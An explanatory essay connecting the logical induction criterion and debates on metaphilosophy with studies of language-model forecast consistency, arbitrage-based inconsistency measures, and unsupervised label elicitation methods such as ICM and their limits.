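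The logical induction criterion can be read as an explication of good reasoning, much as Turing's definition is an explication of calculation. The criterion is exact and has already proved fruitful, but it changes with the time limit on traders, and nobody has shown that one limit is the right one. Turing's definition is more stable, since giving his machine more tapes or more symbols doesn't change which functions it can compute. In 1946 Gödel praised the concept of computability for not depending on the chosen formalism.

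Another commenter gave the theory a more modest role, as a step towards understanding good reasoning. The commenter compared researchers who build reasoning machines without that understanding to engineers who build rockets without calculus. Abram Demski's sequence *Implications of Logical Induction* similarly uses the theory to question basic principles of probability and decision theory. In both cases, people rather than a logical inductor do the philosophy, and the theory serves as an example of what a reasoner can achieve.

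### Is there a correct way to do philosophy?

Dai returned to the subject in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), where he asks why almost nobody else works on it. He wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning ought to work, partly because he thinks people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognize good philosophy.

Connor Leahy, who was then running an AI company, replied that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. But he allowed that people might find something deep, as they did when different definitions of computation proved equivalent. He also thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Dai asked for examples of people who had clarified philosophical questions by getting more of that contact.

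Another commenter offered a compromise, in which people learn rules of thumb where they get feedback and then try them on philosophy. For example, Dutch books came from real betting before philosophers applied them to rationality. Dai said this didn't fit his own experience, and that such coarse rules couldn't explain detailed philosophical reasoning. Turing's work partly supports both views. He ran no experiment, but he was analyzing a familiar activity, and his readers could compare each premise with their own experience of doing sums.

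Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, would start from that theory instead. She doubts that philosophy is a natural category, and thinks it is just the subjects in which people don't yet agree on what counts as success. A theory of agents could include models of agents that reason about philosophical questions, such as one that translates its intuitive knowledge into a formal language. Her informal standard is that a good answer seems intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection. Someone objected that intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers don't converge. Of these three requirements, logical induction helps most with consistency. It gives simple sentences slight protection from extreme probabilities, but doesn't require answers to be intuitive.

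### Finding new concepts

Thane Ruthenis tries to define the step that logical induction takes for granted. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* equates philosophical reasoning with deriving a new ontology, a small set of concepts that describes a whole domain fairly accurately. Working out what follows within an existing ontology can be very difficult, but Ruthenis doesn't count it as philosophical.

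Ruthenis's formal version uses John Wentworth's idea of natural latents. Let L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on be detailed facts about a domain, such as the features of individual trees. A good high-level description H should contain what they have in common, so that once one knows H, the other trees say almost nothing more about any given tree:

P(Lᵢ | H and all the other L's) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H).

The same H must also work for new cases. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but to account for changes in weight, they had to assume it had positive mass in some materials and negative mass in others.

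In Turing's case, the L's might be particular methods, such as long division and finding square roots, and H the idea of following a finite table of instructions. The formula needs probabilities for mathematical facts that nobody has worked out, and a logical inductor could in principle supply them. Someone would still have to search for H. Ruthenis suspects that people do this by trying many possibilities semi-randomly, with shortcuts that nobody has identified. Ruthenis also leaves open how to choose the L's, which is harder in ethics than in arithmetic, where everyone agrees that long division is a calculation.

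Ruthenis takes continuing disagreement among experts as a sign that none of the proposed ontologies is correct. If this is meant as a firm rule, the history of computation is a counterexample. Gödel and Church disagreed for about two years over a definition that was correct all along, until a better argument for the same class of functions ended the disagreement.

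## Language models: does consistency track truth without answers?

The logical induction criterion mostly requires consistency on questions that are never settled. Nobody can check whether consistent reasoners also end up closer to the truth on open philosophical questions, but language models, programs that learn to predict text, allow an indirect test. Researchers can hide the answers to some questions, judge a model's probabilities by consistency alone, and then compare those probabilities with the answers.

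Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI systems for consistency when people can't tell whether the systems are right. For example, few people can say whether a strong chess program has evaluated a position correctly, but anyone can see a mistake if it gives opposite evaluations of two equivalent boards. They found such cases in chess, and also found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sports record would get worse over time, which is impossible.

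### Pricing an inconsistency

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea for forecasts of real events. Its ten checks are a priori, although forecasting isn't, because they use only the logical relations between questions. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, two wordings of the same question must get the same probability, and the probability of "P and Q" must equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P.

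The arbitrage measure of inconsistency is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. It treats the forecasts as opening prices in a market where trading moves the prices. A trader who moves the price of a sentence from p to q gains ln(q/p) dollars if the sentence is true and ln((1-q)/(1-p)) dollars if it is false. If prices stayed fixed, the trader could repeat the same bet and make an unlimited profit from even a tiny inconsistency.

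Suppose a model gives an event a 70% probability under one wording of a question and 40% under another. If these probabilities are treated as market prices, a trader can move both to 55.5%. If the event happens, the trader loses 23.2 cents on the first wording and gains 32.8 cents on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 39.4 cents on the first and loses 29.9 cents on the second. The trader makes about 9.5 cents either way.

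Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least one cent, which is roughly what a trader can make from a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The measure is stricter near certainty. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the trader can make 5.7 cents from them.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

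The study covered eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The models answered 242 forecasting questions from prediction websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after their training data ended. They answered each question separately, without seeing their answers to related ones. Even o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, failed the negation check more than half the time.

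The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The correlation between the arbitrage measure, averaged over all ten checks, and the Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The check on "P and Q" given above had the strongest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but -0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters who broke the rule more badly were somewhat more accurate.

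General ability explains part of the pattern, since better models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a standard set of college-level exam questions also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for consistency.

A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. Someone who gives 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. The three checks this person fails were the three that correlated best with accuracy on the news questions, although one of them correlated poorly on the website questions. A check seems more informative if ignorance isn't enough to pass it.

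Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, replaced separate consistency checks with one calculation that covers every logical relation among a chosen set of events. They asked 15 models about stock returns. One model gave a probability of 40.00% to a return in one range, 38.33% to the next range, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The combined probability should have been 78.33%, so a trader betting against the model could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

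The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least coherent. The models' ranking by coherence was close to their ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But some models' training data may have included the actual returns. A model that memorized them would be both accurate and coherent, so memorization could account for some of the agreement between the rankings.

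*JevBench* (2026) reports a weaker rank correlation of 0.64 between coherence and accuracy across 21 models. The correlation exists mostly because some families of models were bad at both. The three most accurate models ranked only seventh, tenth and fifteenth on coherence.

Comparing different answers from the same model controls for the model's general ability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) made this comparison using the rule that a claim's overall probability must be the weighted average of its probabilities in each possible case. Large violations were a sign of inaccurate answers in every model tested. This makes sense because if a model gives both 70% and 40% as answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, although two matching answers can also both be wrong.

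### Correcting the forecasts

Since inconsistent forecasts tend to be inaccurate, making them consistent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o mini with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. The program generates questions related to the original one, gets forecasts for all of them, and replaces the original forecast with the price the trader would have moved it to. It can repeat the process on the corrected forecasts.

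Four rounds with the negation check reduced the average guaranteed profit on that check from 3.6 to 0.4 cents. But the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, and so did the results on some other checks. On one check of "P and Q", the profit rose from 0.6 to 3.5 cents. Four rounds with rewordings instead of negation improved the Brier score to 0.175. Overall, the researchers found no reliable gain in accuracy.

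This does not contradict the theorem, mentioned in connection with Dutch books, that for any incoherent set of probabilities another set is closer to the truth whatever happens. The theorem is about the set as a whole, and individual forecasts can still get worse. Changing two forecasts of the same event from 70% and 40% to 55% each reduces their total squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it doesn't. But if the event happens, the change makes the 70% forecast less accurate. ArbitrageForecaster's Brier score counts only the original questions, so if a model is worse at negated questions than at the originals, averaging the two will probably make its score worse.

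Doing better requires knowing which forecast to change. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small language model to read the reasoning behind a group of related GPT-5.1 forecasts and revise them together. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed all the inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Without the reasoning, the trained model improved the score by 2.7%.

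The small model had also learned from past questions with known outcomes, so its success doesn't show that consistency is enough for accuracy. A language model without this training removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse.

Training a model for accuracy can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained to forecast outcomes and then tested on the ten checks. The training reduced the arbitrage measure by 15% overall, although the model got worse at negation.

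### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to produce answers instead of correcting them. Developers usually train models on labels from people, but people can't reliably label tasks that are too hard for them. The researchers' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a list of unlabeled claims and a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It looks for true and false labels with a high score on

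U = α × (mutual predictability) - (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. To calculate mutual predictability, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds up these logarithms.

An example from the paper has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. There are 16 ways to label them true or false. The two claims in each pair contradict each other, so requiring exactly one to be true leaves four. Mutual predictability is higher for the two labelings that treat both pairs alike. One calls honesty and correct code more harmless, and the other calls lying and cheating more harmless. Both are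 equally consistent, but ICM selects the first because the pretrained model already associates "harmless" with honesty.

With thousands of claims, ICM can't try every labeling. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim and gives it the label that is most probable under the model, given the other labels. If this causes a contradiction, ICM looks for the consistent pair of labels with the best score. It keeps any change that raises the overall score. To escape early mistakes, it occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, but it becomes less likely to do so as the search goes on.

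The researchers compared ICM's labels with labels from outside the model. They also tested an older method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches a model's internals for a signal that has opposite values for a statement and its negation.

| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM | Accuracy with CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school math problem correct? | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
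| Is this answer, to a question that invites misconceptions, true? | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless? | Human judgments | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not given |

ICM's labels worked almost as well as the correct answers and better than the human judgments. The researchers were suspicious of such good results, so they deleted the true labels from their files and reran the method. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code. They then used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

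The paper also describes a task designed to make ICM fail. The researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun, then used ICM to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the pretrained model connects good poetry with the sun. The researchers concede that the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model, and that people still have to check whether the model is applying the intended one.

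### Where the right labels come from

Consistency by itself explains little of this success. Choosing one post from each pair guaranteed that the five people who labeled the blog posts were consistent, but they were right only about 60% of the time. CCS, which relies mainly on consistency, did much worse than ICM. When the researchers removed ICM's penalty for contradictions, accuracy on the questions about misconceptions fell only moderately, but on the chatbot replies the method nearly always failed by giving every claim the same label. Consistency therefore seems to help mostly by ruling out such trivial solutions. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the success to mutual predictability.

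Mutual predictability depends on what the model already knows. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of such methods in which coherence measures how well a set of answers fits the pretrained model. The search uses no labels, but pretraining used a vast amount of human writing, so the paper calls the whole process semi-supervised.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found further evidence that the models already had the knowledge. They showed models a few examples with random labels, which contain no information about the right answers. This closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between showing no examples and showing many correct ones, apparently because the examples helped the model recognize the task. A simple method that reuses the model's own predictions as examples, and makes them consistent,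 closed 83% to 100% of the gap. But when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct answers improved accuracy by about ten points, while the simple methods gained less or collapsed. Correct answers can teach a model new things that its own labels may not.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the chatbot replies, its labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%. Someone without the answers wouldn't have known to stop at the peak.

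The choice of tasks also helped. In the test about misconceptions, the consistency rule required answers to have the same label whenever their true labels matched, so only someone who already had the answers could apply it. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the rule treats London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as either all right or all wrong. A model that can tell London is a capital can therefore label all four answers as the benchmark does.

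### Questions with no agreed answer

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that the usual tests are easy in other ways: truth is the most noticeable difference between the claims, true and false claims are about equally common, and every claim has a definite answer. They built tests without these advantages for several related methods, including an alternative to ICM that needs less compute.

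In one test, the researchers added a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a math problem, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another, they asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leanings better than their factual correctness.

The test closest to philosophy mixed solutions to math problems with liberal and conservative claims about what society ought to do. The researchers wanted confident scores for the math and intermediate scores for the political claims. Some methods distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well, but all of them gave about equally confident scores to the political claims and the math.

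Someone who thinks political claims can be true needn't object to a model being confident about them. But a confident score from these methods doesn't show whether a question has an answer, or whether the model has found it. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would most want to use the methods where they have no answers to check against.

### How the tests differ from the logical induction criterion

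These experiments count even one inconsistent answer against a model, whereas a logical inductor can be inconsistent on any finite number of days. But a model that passes every check might still violate the logical induction criterion. The forecaster who gives 99% to a 7 for each digit of pi can be consistent by dividing the remaining 1% among the other numerals. An arbitrageur has to profit whatever the digits are, so it can't make money from this forecaster, but a trader in logical induction can.

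The criterion therefore tests accuracy as well as consistency when answers arrive. Without answers, it is more like the experiments, but it still rules out some consistent forecasters. Andrews and Sarkar note that someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. But a logical inductor can't settle on certainty about an independent sentence.

The experiments also test only the relations researchers choose. Adding events to Andrews and Sarkar's calculation can reveal new inconsistencies but never removes old ones, so a model that looks coherent on 14 events may not be coherent on 100. ArbitrageForecaster's correction for negation made results on other checks worse because it accounted for only one kind of trader. Logical induction's algorithm avoids this by combining the traders' orders before setting prices. Doing something similar for a language model soon becomes expensive.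 One round of ArbitrageForecaster with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million. Paleka and colleagues estimated the cost at $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

Unlike the criterion, ICM gives a definite answer to a single question today, because it starts with a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. If someone used it to label the five conditions in population ethics, the consistency requirement would make it reject at least one. The choice would probably depend on how people have written about the subject.
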